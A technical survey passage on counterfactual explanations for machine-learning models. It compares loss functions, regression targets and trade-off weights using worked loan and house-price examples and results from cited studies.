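In *GradCFA*, Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025) let the user choose between hinge loss and binary cross-entropy for two classes, and recommend cross-entropy when the counterfactual should closely resemble the desired class in probability. Their hinge formula, max(0, 1 − y·f(x')), applies to the "predicted outcome", and their two-class network ends in a sigmoid, which turns a logit into a probability. If f(x') is that probability, p, the loss for approval is 1 − p, which has no flat region and reaches zero only when p = 1. The formula works as a hinge loss only if f(x') is the logit.

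### Measured comparisons

Few researchers have changed the output distance while holding everything else fixed. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) includes one such test. Its method keeps counterfactuals realistic by using a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how likely an input is. Its classification loss drops to zero once the probability passes the threshold by a small amount ε. Replacing this loss with binary cross-entropy or its multi-class form produced counterfactuals significantly further from the original inputs. The paper attributes this to cross-entropy pushing confidence higher even past the threshold, as expected from its slope.

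Sanderson and colleagues compared four complete methods on 690 credit applications with 14 features. The input distance in the table is the average change per feature, measured in MADs.

| Method | Output distance | Mean probability of the desired class | Input distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | Squared error | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| DiCE | Hinge loss | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| CARE | Hinge loss | 0.66 | 0.18 |
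| GradCFA | Hinge loss or cross-entropy | 0.78 | 0.15 |

The 2017 method's counterfactuals were closest to the original applications and barely crossed the threshold on average. But greater confidence did not always require a greater distance, since GradCFA's counterfactuals were closer than CARE's and were classified with more confidence. The methods differ in their solvers and in the other terms they minimise, so the differences in the table can't be attributed to the loss alone. DiCE's average of 0.64 is below 0.73, the probability at which its loss reaches zero, which suggests that its stopping rule or its clean-up mattered as much as its margin.

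An older experiment favours squared error, though for a different task. Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021), in *CounterNet*, train a classifier together with a second network that generates the counterfactuals. Their validity term is

(f(x) − (1 − f(x')))²

so the target for x' is the mirror image of the model's own prediction for x. An applicant with a probability of 0.12 gets a target of 0.88, which for the loan means £50,000 more income. Someone refused at 0.45 gets a target of only 0.55. The more firmly the model refuses an applicant, the further past the threshold the target lies, although the lender requires the same score from everyone.

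Guo and colleagues replaced the squared error in both the prediction term and the validity term with binary cross-entropy. The validity loss then fluctuated much more during training on three datasets, which covered incomes, credit lines and online students. They also report that squared error worked over a wider range of learning rates, the step sizes used in training.

Step size may explain part of the result. The slope of squared error towards 1 never exceeds 0.30 per unit of logit, while that of cross-entropy can approach 1, so cross-entropy produces larger steps at the same learning rate. The ablation reports learning curves but not the validity or distance of the finished counterfactuals. It also changes two terms at once, so it is unclear which one caused the instability. The ablation is evidence about training a generator jointly with a classifier, and a solver that holds the model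 fixed and adjusts one application doesn't face the same conflict between objectives.

The same study found that label smoothing made training more stable. The classifier learned from labels drawn at random between 0.8 and 0.95 for positive cases and between 0.05 and 0.2 for negative ones, instead of 1 and 0. With these labels, as with a soft target for x', predicting a probability of exactly 0 or 1 no longer minimizes the loss.

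### The case for confident examples

Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* that some readers want confidence beyond the threshold, which has so far been treated as unnecessary. They want a counterfactual to be realistic and unambiguous. If the original image is a handwritten 9 and the target is a 4, the closest image classified as a 4 may look like either digit. A doctor studying how a model detects breast cancer would learn more from a clear case than from a borderline one.

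They connect this to two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, and it should be high for inputs unlike the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from overlap between the classes, as when one buyer values a house above $300,000 and another values it below that. An input with little of either should be typical of the training data and clearly belong to one class.

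To estimate both, they average the probabilities from an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. They measure total uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged probabilities, −Σ p̄ log p̄, which is zero when the ensemble gives one class a probability of 1. Cross-entropy towards the target class is also zero when that class is the target. Minimising cross-entropy therefore also minimises the entropy, so they need no separate term for realism.

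They also drop the input distance from the objective. To keep changes few, their algorithm finds the feature with the largest cross-entropy gradient, changes it by a fixed amount, and repeats. It stops when the average probability of the target class passes a confidence level γ or when it runs out of steps. The loss has no minimum, but the search still ends once the probability passes γ. For the loan, a γ of 0.9 would mean an income rise of about £52,500.

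Schut and colleagues compared their method with JSMA, the adversarial attack they adapted, and with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method. They measured realism with IM1, a score based on autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and rebuild it. IM1 is the error when an autoencoder trained on the target class rebuilds the counterfactual, divided by the error when one trained on the original class does, so lower is better. Each figure is an average of 100 test cases over ten runs.

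| Data | Method | Realism (IM1) | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | JSMA | 1.11 | 14.4 |
| | Prototypes | 1.12 | 47.7 |
| | Schut and colleagues | 0.98 | 38.3 |
| Breast cancer | JSMA | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| | Prototypes | 2.81 | 1.27 |
| | Schut and colleagues | 0.89 | 2.57 |
| Boston housing | JSMA | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| | Prototypes | 2.55 | 0.73 |
| | Schut and colleagues | 0.85 | 1.47 |

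The researchers' counterfactuals had the best realism score on all three datasets. On the two tabular datasets, they were about twice as far from the original input as either competitor's, and on the digits they were 2.7 times as far as JSMA's. The added distance is a serious drawback for an applicant who has to earn the extra income, but it may be acceptable to a doctor who only has to read the example. The researchers relied on an automatic score and did not ask people whether the examples were clearer.

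The argument depends on a classifier whose confidence falls on inputs far from the data. The invented lender's model is linear, so an applicant with an income of £10 million would get a probability of almost exactly 1 despite resembling nobody in the files. Minimising cross-entropy with such a model finds extreme applications rather than typical ones. An ensemble helps because its members' predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the average probability.

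A confidence requirement can also be separate from the loss. *QUCE* (2024) minimises −log p for the target class but accepts a counterfactual only if that probability reaches a set threshold. Such a test rejects invalid counterfactuals whichever loss the search uses. It doesn't prevent overshooting unless the search also stops at the first counterfactual that passes.

### More than two classes

With several classes, an explanation can target a specific class or any class other than the original. Suppose the lender adds a third outcome, referral to an underwriter, and its model picks the outcome with the highest score. For this applicant, refusal has a fixed score of 0. The approval score starts at −2 and rises by 0.08 per extra £1,000 of income, and the referral score starts at −0.6 and rises by 0.04 per extra £1,000.

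An income rise of £15,000 brings referral level with refusal, so it is the closest counterfactual if any other class is acceptable. Approval overtakes referral only at £35,000. The first counterfactual explains why the lender refused outright, but someone who needs the loan wants to know the second.

Probability thresholds that suit two classes work poorly with more. At £35,000, approval ties for the highest score with a probability of only 0.41, because the probabilities of the three outcomes must sum to 1. Requiring a probability of 0.5 for approval would raise the amount needed to £42,200. If the explanation only needs an outcome other than refusal, a rise of £7,800 would satisfy a rule that refusal must fall below 0.5, even though refusal would still have the highest score.

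Comparing raw scores avoids both errors. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) writes validity as a set of conditions for an exact solver. If the counterfactual must belong to a named class, that class's score must exceed every other class's score by at least τ. If it can belong to any class except the original, at least one other class's score must exceed the original's by at least τ, and binary variables let the solver choose which. With validity handled by these conditions, the objective contains no output distance. The contrastive method's loss is the penalty version of the second condition, with κ in place of τ.

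Multi-class cross-entropy is −log p for the target class, so it requires a specific target. Schut and colleagues picked the target digit at random for each image and noted that this is harder than letting the counterfactual be any other digit. They suggest this is probably why the prototype method's images looked less realistic in their tests than in its original paper, which allowed any other digit. Comparisons between methods are therefore fair only if both have the same kind of target.

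Squared error also works with named classes. Guo and colleagues represented the target as a list with 1 for the desired class and 0 for the others, and tested this on data with seven types of forest cover. All of their counterfactuals reached the chosen type, compared with 92% for the 2017 method, but at about twice the distance (0.80 versus 0.38). Their printed validity term compares the target with the prediction for the original input, x, when it should use the prediction for the counterfactual, x'. The printed version would train the classifier to assign every input to the target class.

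Sanderson and colleagues say their method is the first they know of for more than two classes, although the contrastive method had already been used to explain a classifier of the ten digits in 2018. They use cross-entropy for such problems, and in their results the distance to a named class depends on the starting point. With normal weight as the target, the average change per feature was 0.21 MADs for people at the first level of overweight and 0.35 for those at the third level of obesity. For the latter group, the nearest other class would probably have been the second level of obesity.

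One example starts from a person who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 100 kg. Getting down to about 76 kg would put them in the normal weight range, usually defined as a body mass index between 18.5 and 25. The five counterfactuals give weights between 51.6 and 62.3 kg, and all also make the person shorter. One combines 51.9 kg with a height of 1.72 metres, a body mass index of 17.5, which is underweight. Cross-entropy is lower for more confident predictions, which may have contributed to these low weights. But the method also optimises for variety among the five counterfactuals and resemblance to real cases, and the example can't separate these effects.

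## Output distances for regression models

A loan decision changes only when the score crosses a threshold, but a predicted house price changes whenever any feature the model uses changes. The closest house with a different price might therefore be slightly wider and worth a penny more. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, call such explanations essentially uninformative because they are so similar to the original input. The user of a regression model therefore has to define what counts as a different result before the search starts. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that searching for a chosen output value works for regression, but the result is often less intuitive than a change of class.

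Suppose a model predicts that a house will sell for £300,000, and the owner's target is £350,000. Each extra square metre of floor area adds £2,500 to the prediction. The MAD of floor area is 20 square metres, so increasing the area by one MAD adds £50,000. There are four common ways to measure the output distance between a prediction and the target, here with prices in thousands of pounds.

- Squared error to one value: (f(x') − 350)²
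- Absolute error to one value: |f(x') − 350|
- Distance to an acceptable range from l to u: max(0, l − f(x'), f(x') − u). For "350 or more" this is max(0, 350 − f(x')).
- Shortfall from a minimum change δ: max(0, δ − |f(x') − f(x)|), with δ = 50 here

| Predicted price (£000) | Squared error | Absolute error | Distance to 350 or more | Shortfall from a change of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
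| 300 (now) | 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 330 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 350 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 370 | 400 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The first two distances suit questions about a specific target value. For example, an owner might ask "What would make this house worth £350,000?", perhaps because the house next door sold for that. In the law-school example, the target was an average grade. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, call the target a reference value and cite the example of someone asking why an item costs $1,200 when it usually costs $1,000.

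A target range suits an owner who needs at least £350,000 to pay off a mortgage. In the R package *counterfactuals*, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) define validity as the distance from the prediction to the nearest edge of the range, or zero if the prediction falls inside it.

A minimum change suits someone checking the model who wants to know what would make a real difference to a valuation. It suits a seller poorly, because a fall to £250,000 satisfies it as well as a rise to £350,000. If only rises count, the target becomes a range that starts at the present prediction plus δ.

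When the target is £350,000, squared error penalises £370,000 and £330,000 equally, although a seller would be delighted with the first and disappointed with the second. This rarely matters for floor area, because a solver can stop when the price reaches the target (or just short of it, since λ is finite). It matters when a feature can't be changed gradually, as with the loan applicant's guarantor. Suppose a loft conversion would raise the prediction to £370,000 and a new kitchen would raise it to £330,000, and the kitchen is the smaller change in MADs. Both have a squared error of 400, so the solver selects the kitchen whatever the value of λ, and the owner ends up £20,000 short. Absolute error gives the same result. Under the range distance, the loft scores 0 and the kitchen 20, so the solver selects the loft if λ is large enough.

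Doubling the distance between the prediction and the target quadruples the squared error but only doubles the absolute error. Squared error also flattens out near the target, which helps gradient methods converge, while absolute error has a kink there. Ha and Bender use squared error to guide the search and absolute error to decide when to stop, because absolute error is easier to interpret.

### Pounds, thousands and millions

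If a prediction is £20,000 away from the target, the squared error is 400 for a model that predicts in thousands of pounds and 400 million for one that predicts in pounds. The input distance stays the same because it is measured in MADs. To get the same explanation after switching from thousands of pounds to pounds, a developer has to divide λ by a million, or by a thousand if the output distance is the absolute error.

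Changing the output's units without rescaling λ can ruin the search. If the model predicts in millions, the £50,000 gap is 0.05 and its square is 0.0025. With λ = 1, closing the gap would save 0.0025 but add 1 MAD of input distance, so the minimum is the original house. If the model predicts in pounds, the same λ makes the loss so steep that gradient steps have to be a million times smaller than for a model that predicts in thousands.

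Dividing the miss by a measure of spread removes the problem. If house prices have a standard deviation of £100,000, a miss of £20,000 is 0.2 standard deviations, and its square is 0.04 in any currency unit. The choice of divisor matters for the same reason it did for features. *CEL*, a benchmark of counterfactual methods (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), sets each regression target at the current prediction plus 20% of the outcome's range. If the houses in a dataset cost between £100,000 and £600,000, the target is a rise of £100,000. Adding a single mansion at £5.1 million changes the target for every other house to a rise of £1 million.

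### Values the model never predicts

Unlike a linear model, which can return any price, a tree ensemble can return only certain prices, because each tree adds one of a limited set of numbers. In an ensemble of two trees, for example, the first might contribute 140, 160 or 185 depending on floor area, and the second 160, 178 or 197 depending on the state of repair. The nine possible predictions are then 300, 318, 320, 337, 338, 345, 357, 363 and 382.

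None of these predictions is exactly 350. Squared error is lowest at 345, where it is 25, compared with 49 at 357, so a point target gives the owner a price below the one they wanted. The range "350 or more" excludes 345 and accepts 357, 363 and 382 equally, so the choice among them depends on the input distance. A range must include at least one value the model can predict. The range from 347 to 353 includes none, and neither does any range above 382, the model's highest prediction.

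An ensemble of several hundred trees has far more steps, and the gaps between them are usually small, but they widen again once the owner rules out some changes. One reason Kinjo gives for keeping the output distance as a penalty is that an exact requirement may have no solution. With a penalty, the solver returns the best compromise it can find, but whoever presents the answer should also give the price the model predicts for it.

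Dandl and colleagues demonstrate a one-sided range on a regression tree that predicts the level of retinol in blood plasma from 13 personal and dietary features. The tree predicted 342.92 nanograms per millilitre for one person, and the target range was 500 or more. Raising the person's beta-carotene level was enough to bring the prediction into the range, while changing age alone made no difference. Their version of *NICE* starts from a real person whose prediction lies in the range and is within 0.5 of the measured value, then copies that person's feature values into the original case until its prediction is also in the range. If the target were a single number, the data might contain no suitable person to start from.

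### How big a change is big enough

A minimum change needs a value for δ. *ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) sets it to a multiple of the outcome's standard deviation and allows separate limits for increases and decreases. With a standard deviation of £100,000, a multiple of 0.5 gives the £50,000 used above. The paper's own example uses a $10,000 house, a standard deviation of $10 and a multiple of 100, so only prices below $9,000 or above $11,000 count. The arithmetic is correct, but hardly any house would be 100 standard deviations away, and the method also has to start from a real case.

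The model's accuracy is a less arbitrary basis for a minimum output distance. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) counts a regression counterfactual as truthful only if its error interval does not overlap the original's. If the house-price model is typically out by £15,000 in either direction, an original prediction of £300,000 has an interval from £285,000 to £315,000. A counterfactual at £320,000 has an interval from £305,000 to £335,000. The two intervals overlap, so the difference could be noise. Only predictions above £330,000 or below £270,000 would pass.

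Valid counterfactuals are harder to find when δ, the minimum required change in the prediction, is larger. *Relax* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to alter one feature at a time, with an L1 input distance and a reward for changing the prediction by at least δ. On Boston house prices, the share of valid counterfactuals from the general agent fell from 81% at δ = 0.2 to 74% at 0.4 and 70% at 0.6, while the number of changed features rose only from 3.02 to 3.21. The model's typical error on these data was 3.36, or $3,360. If δ is in the same units, even the largest threshold was far smaller than this error, and many of the counterfactual prices were not meaningfully different from the original predictions.

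### Spooner and colleagues' alternative to a threshold

Spooner and colleagues object to using any threshold, because a small change in δ can greatly change the explanation. Suppose the first 20 extra square metres add a total of £49,000 to the house's value, and the next 60 add a total of only £2,000. Raising the threshold from £48,000 to £50,000 then increases the extra floor area required from 19.6 to 50 square metres. The question gives the owner no basis for choosing between these thresholds in advance. A threshold also treats every output beyond it as equally good, including those from inputs far from the original.

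They replace the threshold with a potential, a score that the search tries to make as large as possible:

ρ(y) = z²·exp(−z²), where z = (y − f(x))/w

Here y is the output of a candidate and w is the size of change that the user would like. The first factor grows as the output moves away from the present prediction, and the second shrinks. Their product peaks at f(x) + w and f(x) − w, and a one-sided version keeps only the peak in the wanted direction. For a present prediction of 50 and a width of 10:

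| Output y | z | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.0099 |
| 55 | 0.5 | 0.195 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.368 |
| 70 | 2 | 0.073 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.0011 |

An output of 51 scores badly because the change is too small, and 80 scores even worse because the change is too large. This is deliberate, but for anyone who simply wants a higher number, it repeats squared error's fault of penalizing outputs for being too high.

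Inputs with an output of exactly 60 get the best possible score, and squared error to 60 would select the same inputs. The potential adds a graded notion of "close enough", since Spooner and colleagues accept any input whose score is within a chosen fraction of the best attainable. A 5% loss allows outputs from 58.4 to 61.6. For the house, with w at £50,000, the same loss allows rises from £42,200 to £58,200, so about 17 extra square metres are enough and the owner avoids the jump to 50. An ordinary range with the same limits would achieve this too. The potential alone still ranks the 50-metre answer higher because it contains no input distance, though the user can add one. Someone also has to choose w and the permitted loss, so I think the potential reduces the threshold problem but doesn't remove it.

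The potential is also flat at the original input, where z = 0, so a gradient method that started there would not move. Spooner and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimisation, which tests a few inputs, fits a quick-to-compute statistical approximation to the results, and uses it to choose the next input. This method needs no gradients and works on tree ensembles.

The main refinement is to approximate the model's output instead of the potential. Suppose the present prediction is 0, w is 1, and the search has tested two inputs with outputs 0 and 2. Their potentials are 0 and 0.073, which look unpromising. But if the model is continuous, some input between them has an output of 1, which gives the maximum potential of 0.368. An approximation of the outputs makes this clear, while one fitted to the two potentials gives no sign of it. The same tests can also be reused for a second question with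 a different target.

#### Why no solver can always settle the question

Spooner and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input produces an output in a given target set is NP-complete. A proposed input, such as a renovated house, is easy to check by running the model and seeing whether the predicted price is in the set. Finding such a house, or establishing that none exists, is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, because a model can encode the formula and return 1 only when it is true.

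Like the NP-hardness of finding a closest explanation, this is a worst-case result. For a linear price model with simple limits on the features, the answer can be computed in one line of arithmetic. But the result does mean that if a general-purpose solver stops without finding a way to reach £350,000, the owner can't conclude that price is impossible.

#### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, a logistic regression gave people under 30 at least a 90% probability of a high income. The researchers treated this probability as a continuous output and looked for inputs that would lower it to 50%. Their method reached the highest potential of the four they tried and needed few tests of the model. Random search outperformed both a standard gradient-based optimiser and Bayesian optimisation applied directly to the potential.

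The counterfactuals changed the inputs considerably. The paper's method altered working hours by 4.2 a week on average, compared with 10.2 to 12.3 for the other methods, but it also altered age by 16.8 years. All four methods maximised the same potential, so the experiment compares ways of searching and doesn't test whether the potential gives better explanations than a range or a squared error.

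The second experiment used LightGBM, a tree ensemble, to predict the duration of New York taxi rides. The original ride was 0.41 km with one passenger, on a Monday at 10 a.m. The search could add up to two passengers, shift the day or hour by up to two, and vary the distance by one standard deviation.

| Requested change | Most features allowed | Changes found | Change reached |
|---|---|---|---|
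| +20% | 1 | 2.16 km farther | +19.6% |
| +20% | 4 | 0.92 km farther, 2 more passengers, 2 days earlier, 1 hour later | +20.9% |
| +10% | 3 | 0.31 km shorter | +10.1% |
| +50% | 3 | 2.45 km farther, 1 day later, 1 hour earlier | +50.0% |
| +100% | No limit | 3.89 km farther, 2 more passengers, 2 days later, 1 hour later | +57.9% |

The results for the +20% target come close without matching it, as expected from a model whose predictions change in steps, although a longer search might have come closer. The +100% target could not be reached, and a brute-force search confirmed that some targets were impossible. The limits on the features may explain this as much as the trees do. In the +10% result, a ride over a shorter distance takes longer, which is useless as advice but a good reason to inspect the model.

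The percentages probably refer to the logarithm of the duration, which the researchers trained the model on, because it is hard to believe that a ride six times as far takes only 19.6% longer. A 20% increase in the natural logarithm would turn a 100-second ride into a 251-second one.

### Generating an input for a chosen value

Another approach gives the target output to the generator as an input. *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) trains a neural network to compress each input into a code that holds everything unrelated to the prediction, and to rebuild the input from this code and the prediction. To explain a house's predicted price, the method keeps the house's code, replaces the price with a higher one and decodes the two together. It tries a series of prices between the current prediction and the target,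 and stops when the model's prediction for the rebuilt house is within a set tolerance of the target.

Zhao and colleagues reject the simpler approach of sorting outputs into bins and using a classification method. With bins £50,000 wide, an owner whose property is priced at £301,000 and who hopes for £340,000 would get no explanation, because both prices fall in the same bin. For an owner whose property is priced at £349,000, an extra £1,000 would count as a new class.

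They tested the method on rotated digits, used-car prices and house sales in King County, Washington, with a target 0.2 above the present prediction on a normalised scale. These are the results for houses:

| Method | Valid | L1 change | L2 change | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 91.2% | 1.71 | 3.53 | 0.008 |
| Gradient descent on a latent code | 71.2% | 1.74 | 1.95 | 3.5 |
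| Prototypes | 67.5% | 0.87 | 1.40 | 2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.095 |

The new method was the most reliable and, excluding training time, the fastest, but its counterfactual houses were the farthest from the originals in L2 distance. Decoding rebuilds every feature without constraining any to keep its original value, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the poor sparsity. The L1 and L2 columns can't be on the same scale, because the L1 distance for a given change is never smaller than the L2 distance. The comparison also puts the last two methods at a disadvantage. Both were built for classifiers, so the researchers gave them outputs sorted into 20 bins, a conversion the researchers had criticised.

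Ha and Bender apply point targets to a network that estimates age from photographs, with a target age of 80 for young faces and 10 for old ones. One of their two methods edits a latent code and uses the L1 distance between the original and edited codes. In their trials, L1 gave more meaningful edits than L2, and measuring distance in pixels kept the image so close to the original that the predicted age hardly changed.

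They conclude that sparse counterfactuals are harder to find for regression than for classification, because a classifier's decision boundary may be close to the input, while a chosen target value can be far from the current prediction. Their results only partly support this. The latent method changed 3.61 facial attributes on average, but their pixel-based method changed 2.68, fewer than the classifier methods they list. The distance also depends on the target, and a target of 25 instead of 80 would presumably have needed much less editing.

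The searches stopped when the predicted age was within 0.05 of the target on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly the age model's own error. On the edited faces, predictions from a second, separately trained age model differed from the first model's by 0.18 on average for the latent method and 0.26 for the pixel method. Reaching the target on one model is therefore weak evidence that the edited face looks that age. The counterfactuals were more useful for showing which features influence the model's predictions. Many added glasses, and when the researchers put glasses on real faces, the predicted age rose by seven years on average.

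### The thin record of comparisons

Researchers have studied counterfactual explanations far less for regression models than for classifiers. Chen and colleagues could not compare their method with others on house-price data because none of the methods they had chosen could handle regression. Dandl and colleagues found that most Python libraries for counterfactual explanations supported only classifiers. Ha and Bender still called the subject "underexplored" in 2025.

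The *CEL* benchmark of July 2026 has 13 classification datasets and five regression datasets. Furman and colleagues compare two of its 14 methods on regression, one published by Wachter and colleagues in 2017 and a later one by Spooner and colleagues. They call the Wachter method the clear choice. It took 7.4 seconds, compared with 69.5 for the Spooner method, and produced more plausible inputs with similar accuracy and sparsity.

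Neither method was accurate. Outcomes in the benchmark run from 0 to 1, so the target rise of 20% of the range is about 0.2. Both methods missed the target by about 0.1 on average, while returning the original input unchanged would miss by 0.2. Some targets may have been unreachable, since an input whose outcome is already in the top fifth of the range gets a target above the highest outcome in the data. The benchmark's regression models were linear models and neural networks, which suit a gradient method, and did not include tree ensembles, where gradients don't help and the method of Spooner and colleagues is most useful.

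## How the two distances are balanced

The trade-off weight λ sets how much the output distance counts relative to the input distance. With an L1 input distance, the solver returns the original loan application unchanged if λ is too small. If λ is too large, some output distances lead to recommended changes far larger than the lender requires. A value of λ that works for one output distance can fail with another.

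### The dead zone

One MAD of extra income adds 0.8 to the loan applicant's logit, so each unit of logit costs 1/0.8 = 1.25 MADs of input distance. Debt and years in the job are more expensive, at 1.67 and 2.5 MADs per unit. Raising income a little further improves the objective only if the weighted output distance falls faster than the input distance grows:

λ × output slope × 0.8 > 1

The output slope is the rate at which the output distance falls as the logit rises. If this slope is below 1.25/λ at the original application, no small change improves the objective. The dead zone is the range of λ for which the best answer is to change nothing. For larger λ, income rises until the output slope has dropped to 1.25/λ. The 1.25 here is 1/0.8, and for another linear model, the largest scaled sensitivity replaces 0.8.

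For the loan, with s as the logit and a starting value of −2, this gives:

- Squared error on the logit has a slope of 2|s|, which is 4 at the start. The dead zone ends at λ = 1.25/4 = 0.3125. Income then rises until the logit is 0.625/λ short of approval.
- Absolute error on the logit has a slope of 1 all the way to the threshold. Nothing changes below λ = 1.25, and above it the whole gap closes at once.
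- Hinge loss with a margin of 1 has the same slope, but it continues to a logit of 1. The answer jumps at the same λ and lands further away.
- Cross-entropy towards approval has a slope of 1 − p, which is 0.88 at the start. The dead zone ends at λ = 1.42, and income then rises until 1 − p = 1.25/λ.

The table gives the income rise, in thousands of pounds, that minimises the whole objective. Debt and years in the job never change.

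| Output distance | Dead zone ends at λ | λ = 1 | λ = 2.5 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | As λ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, logit | 0.3125 | +17.2 | +21.9 | +23.4 | +24.2 | Approaches +25 |
| Absolute error, logit | 1.25 | 0 | +25 | +25 | +25 | Stays at +25 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1.25 | 0 | +37.5 | +37.5 | +37.5 | Stays at +37.5 |
| Cross-entropy towards 1 | 1.42 | 0 | +25 | +38.7 | +49.3 | No limit |
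| Squared error, probability towards 1 | 4.75 | 0 | 0 | +25 | +35.7 | No limit |

Only absolute error gives exactly £25,000 over a wide range of λ. Its drawback is that it adds a kink at the point where the solver should stop, and the L1 distance already has kinks of its own.

A fixed λ also treats applicants unequally when the output distance is squared error on the logit. With λ = 1, every applicant with a logit below −0.625 gets a counterfactual at −0.625, which is still a refusal. Applicants between −0.625 and 0 get their original application back, so those closest to approval receive no explanation. Absolute error avoids this because its slope is the same for everyone.

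Each feature has its own dead zone, which matters once the best feature reaches a limit. Suppose again that income can rise by at most £15,000 and the output distance is absolute error. With λ = 1.5, the counterfactual raises income by the full £15,000 but leaves the output 0.8 short of approval. Debt starts to change only when λ exceeds 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67.

DiCE puts the weight on the input distance, so it fails to find counterfactuals when the weight is too high rather than too low. This may be why *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* had to lower DiCE's weight to get counterfactuals.

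### No dead zone under squared L2

A squared L2 distance has no dead zone, because a small first step adds almost nothing to it. With squared error on the logit and λ = 0.1, which is well inside the L1 dead zone, the counterfactual for the loan example has £1,400 more income, £320 less debt and about three more months in the job. All three changes grow with λ, and the remaining gap in the logit is 2/(1 + 1.16λ), which never reaches zero.

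Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive this solution for any linear score. They put the weight, here called c, on the distance. If w is the list of sensitivities and m the gap, their formula simplifies to

x' − x = m·w / (c + ‖w‖²)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared sensitivities. The formula leaves a shortfall of m·c/(c + ‖w‖²), which is zero only if c is zero. The paper nevertheless gives an "optimal" weight of ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), at which the counterfactual supposedly meets the target exactly. For the loan, that weight is 1.16/0.16 = 7.25, and it leaves 1.72 of the 2 units of logit unclosed. The paper relies on this weight to show that the 2017 method and two adversarial attacks can give identical answers. For DeepFool, the attack that steps straight to the nearest boundary, the match does hold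 in the limit as c approaches zero.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also describe raising their weight until the score reaches the target. But raising a weight on the input distance moves the counterfactual back towards the original input.

### Raising λ in steps

Wachter and colleagues solve for x', raise λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. This works well with squared error on the logit, where the answers approach £25,000 from below as λ rises, and raising λ once too often only makes the problem harder to solve. With the target set slightly past the threshold, at a logit of 0.1, λ = 10 gives an income rise of £25,500, which is enough for the lender to approve. Cross-entropy with a soft target of 0.5 behaves similarly, giving a rise of £18,600 at λ = 10.

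With cross-entropy towards 1, the answer crosses the threshold at λ = 2.5 and keeps going. If the stopping rule asks for a probability close to 1, say 0.99, the procedure raises λ to 125 and the income by £82,400. It should stop at the first approved answer instead, and even then the size of the steps matters:

| λ starts at 1 and grows by | Last refused answer | First approved answer |
|---|---|---|
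| 10% each time | +£23,500 | +£25,900 |
| Doubling | +£18,600 | +£34,900 |
| A factor of ten | No change | +£49,300 |

A developer can remove most of the overshoot by trying values of λ between the last one that produced a refused answer and the first that produced an approved one. This search doesn't work for the hinge loss, because no λ singles out an answer between no change and £37,500. The developer has to reduce the margin or move the finished counterfactual back towards the original input until it only just passes.

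Experiments on real data show the same general trade-off. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) varies the weights on validity and on an L2 distance for the Adult, Compas and HELOC datasets. Increasing the distance weight gave closer counterfactuals, but typically fewer of them reached the target class. Increasing the validity weight had the opposite effect.

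### What random starting points change

Wachter and colleagues start the search from random points, which can lead to different minima, and suggest offering these as alternative explanations. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* objects that for a linear classifier the objective is convex whatever the value of λ, so every starting point leads to the same minimum. This is true when the output distance is squared error on the logit, but squared error on the probability is not convex even for a linear model, because its slope nearly vanishes for applicants whose predicted probability of approval is close to zero.

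For example, an applicant with a logit of −6 needs £75,000 more income. With squared error towards 1, a solver that starts from the original application and takes small steps doesn't move until λ reaches about 254. With cross-entropy, it moves at about 1.25. But with squared error and a λ of 20, raising the income by £92,500 gives a total of 10.0, compared with 19.9 for changing nothing. The solver misses this answer because small increases in income raise the total. If only income varies, a search has to start at least £33,000 above the original income to find it.

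Random starts therefore help the solver reach the better minimum, but they don't change where that minimum is. They also reduce overshooting when λ rises in steps. A solver that always starts from the original application stays there until λ reaches 254, then jumps to an income rise of about £111,600. Keeping the best result from many starts gives the first approved answer at a λ of about 9.5, with a rise of £85,000. This is still £10,000 more than approval requires, because the true minimum also jumps as λ rises.

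With a target of 0.5, as in the 2017 diabetes search, the slope is even flatter at the start, so the search for the person at −6 would need a λ of about 509 to move away from the original application in small steps.

Random starts don't guarantee success with a neural network. Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, tested ten methods on four datasets after deleting one to three values from each input and filling in estimates. Nine methods always found a counterfactual in the target class. The 2017 method found one 84.6% of the time on average, and failed most often on data from a power plant. Valid counterfactuals did exist in these cases, since a method that searched for the closest one with an exact solver always succeeded. Leofante and colleagues attribute the failures to gradient descent getting stuck in local minima.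 That may not be the whole explanation, because a λ that stayed too low would also produce invalid counterfactuals, and they report that the method's settings affect its validity.

### Requiring the target instead of weighting it

Requiring approval as a hard constraint makes λ unnecessary. The solver minimises the L1 distance among approved applications and returns one with £25,000 more income, without a dead zone or overshoot.

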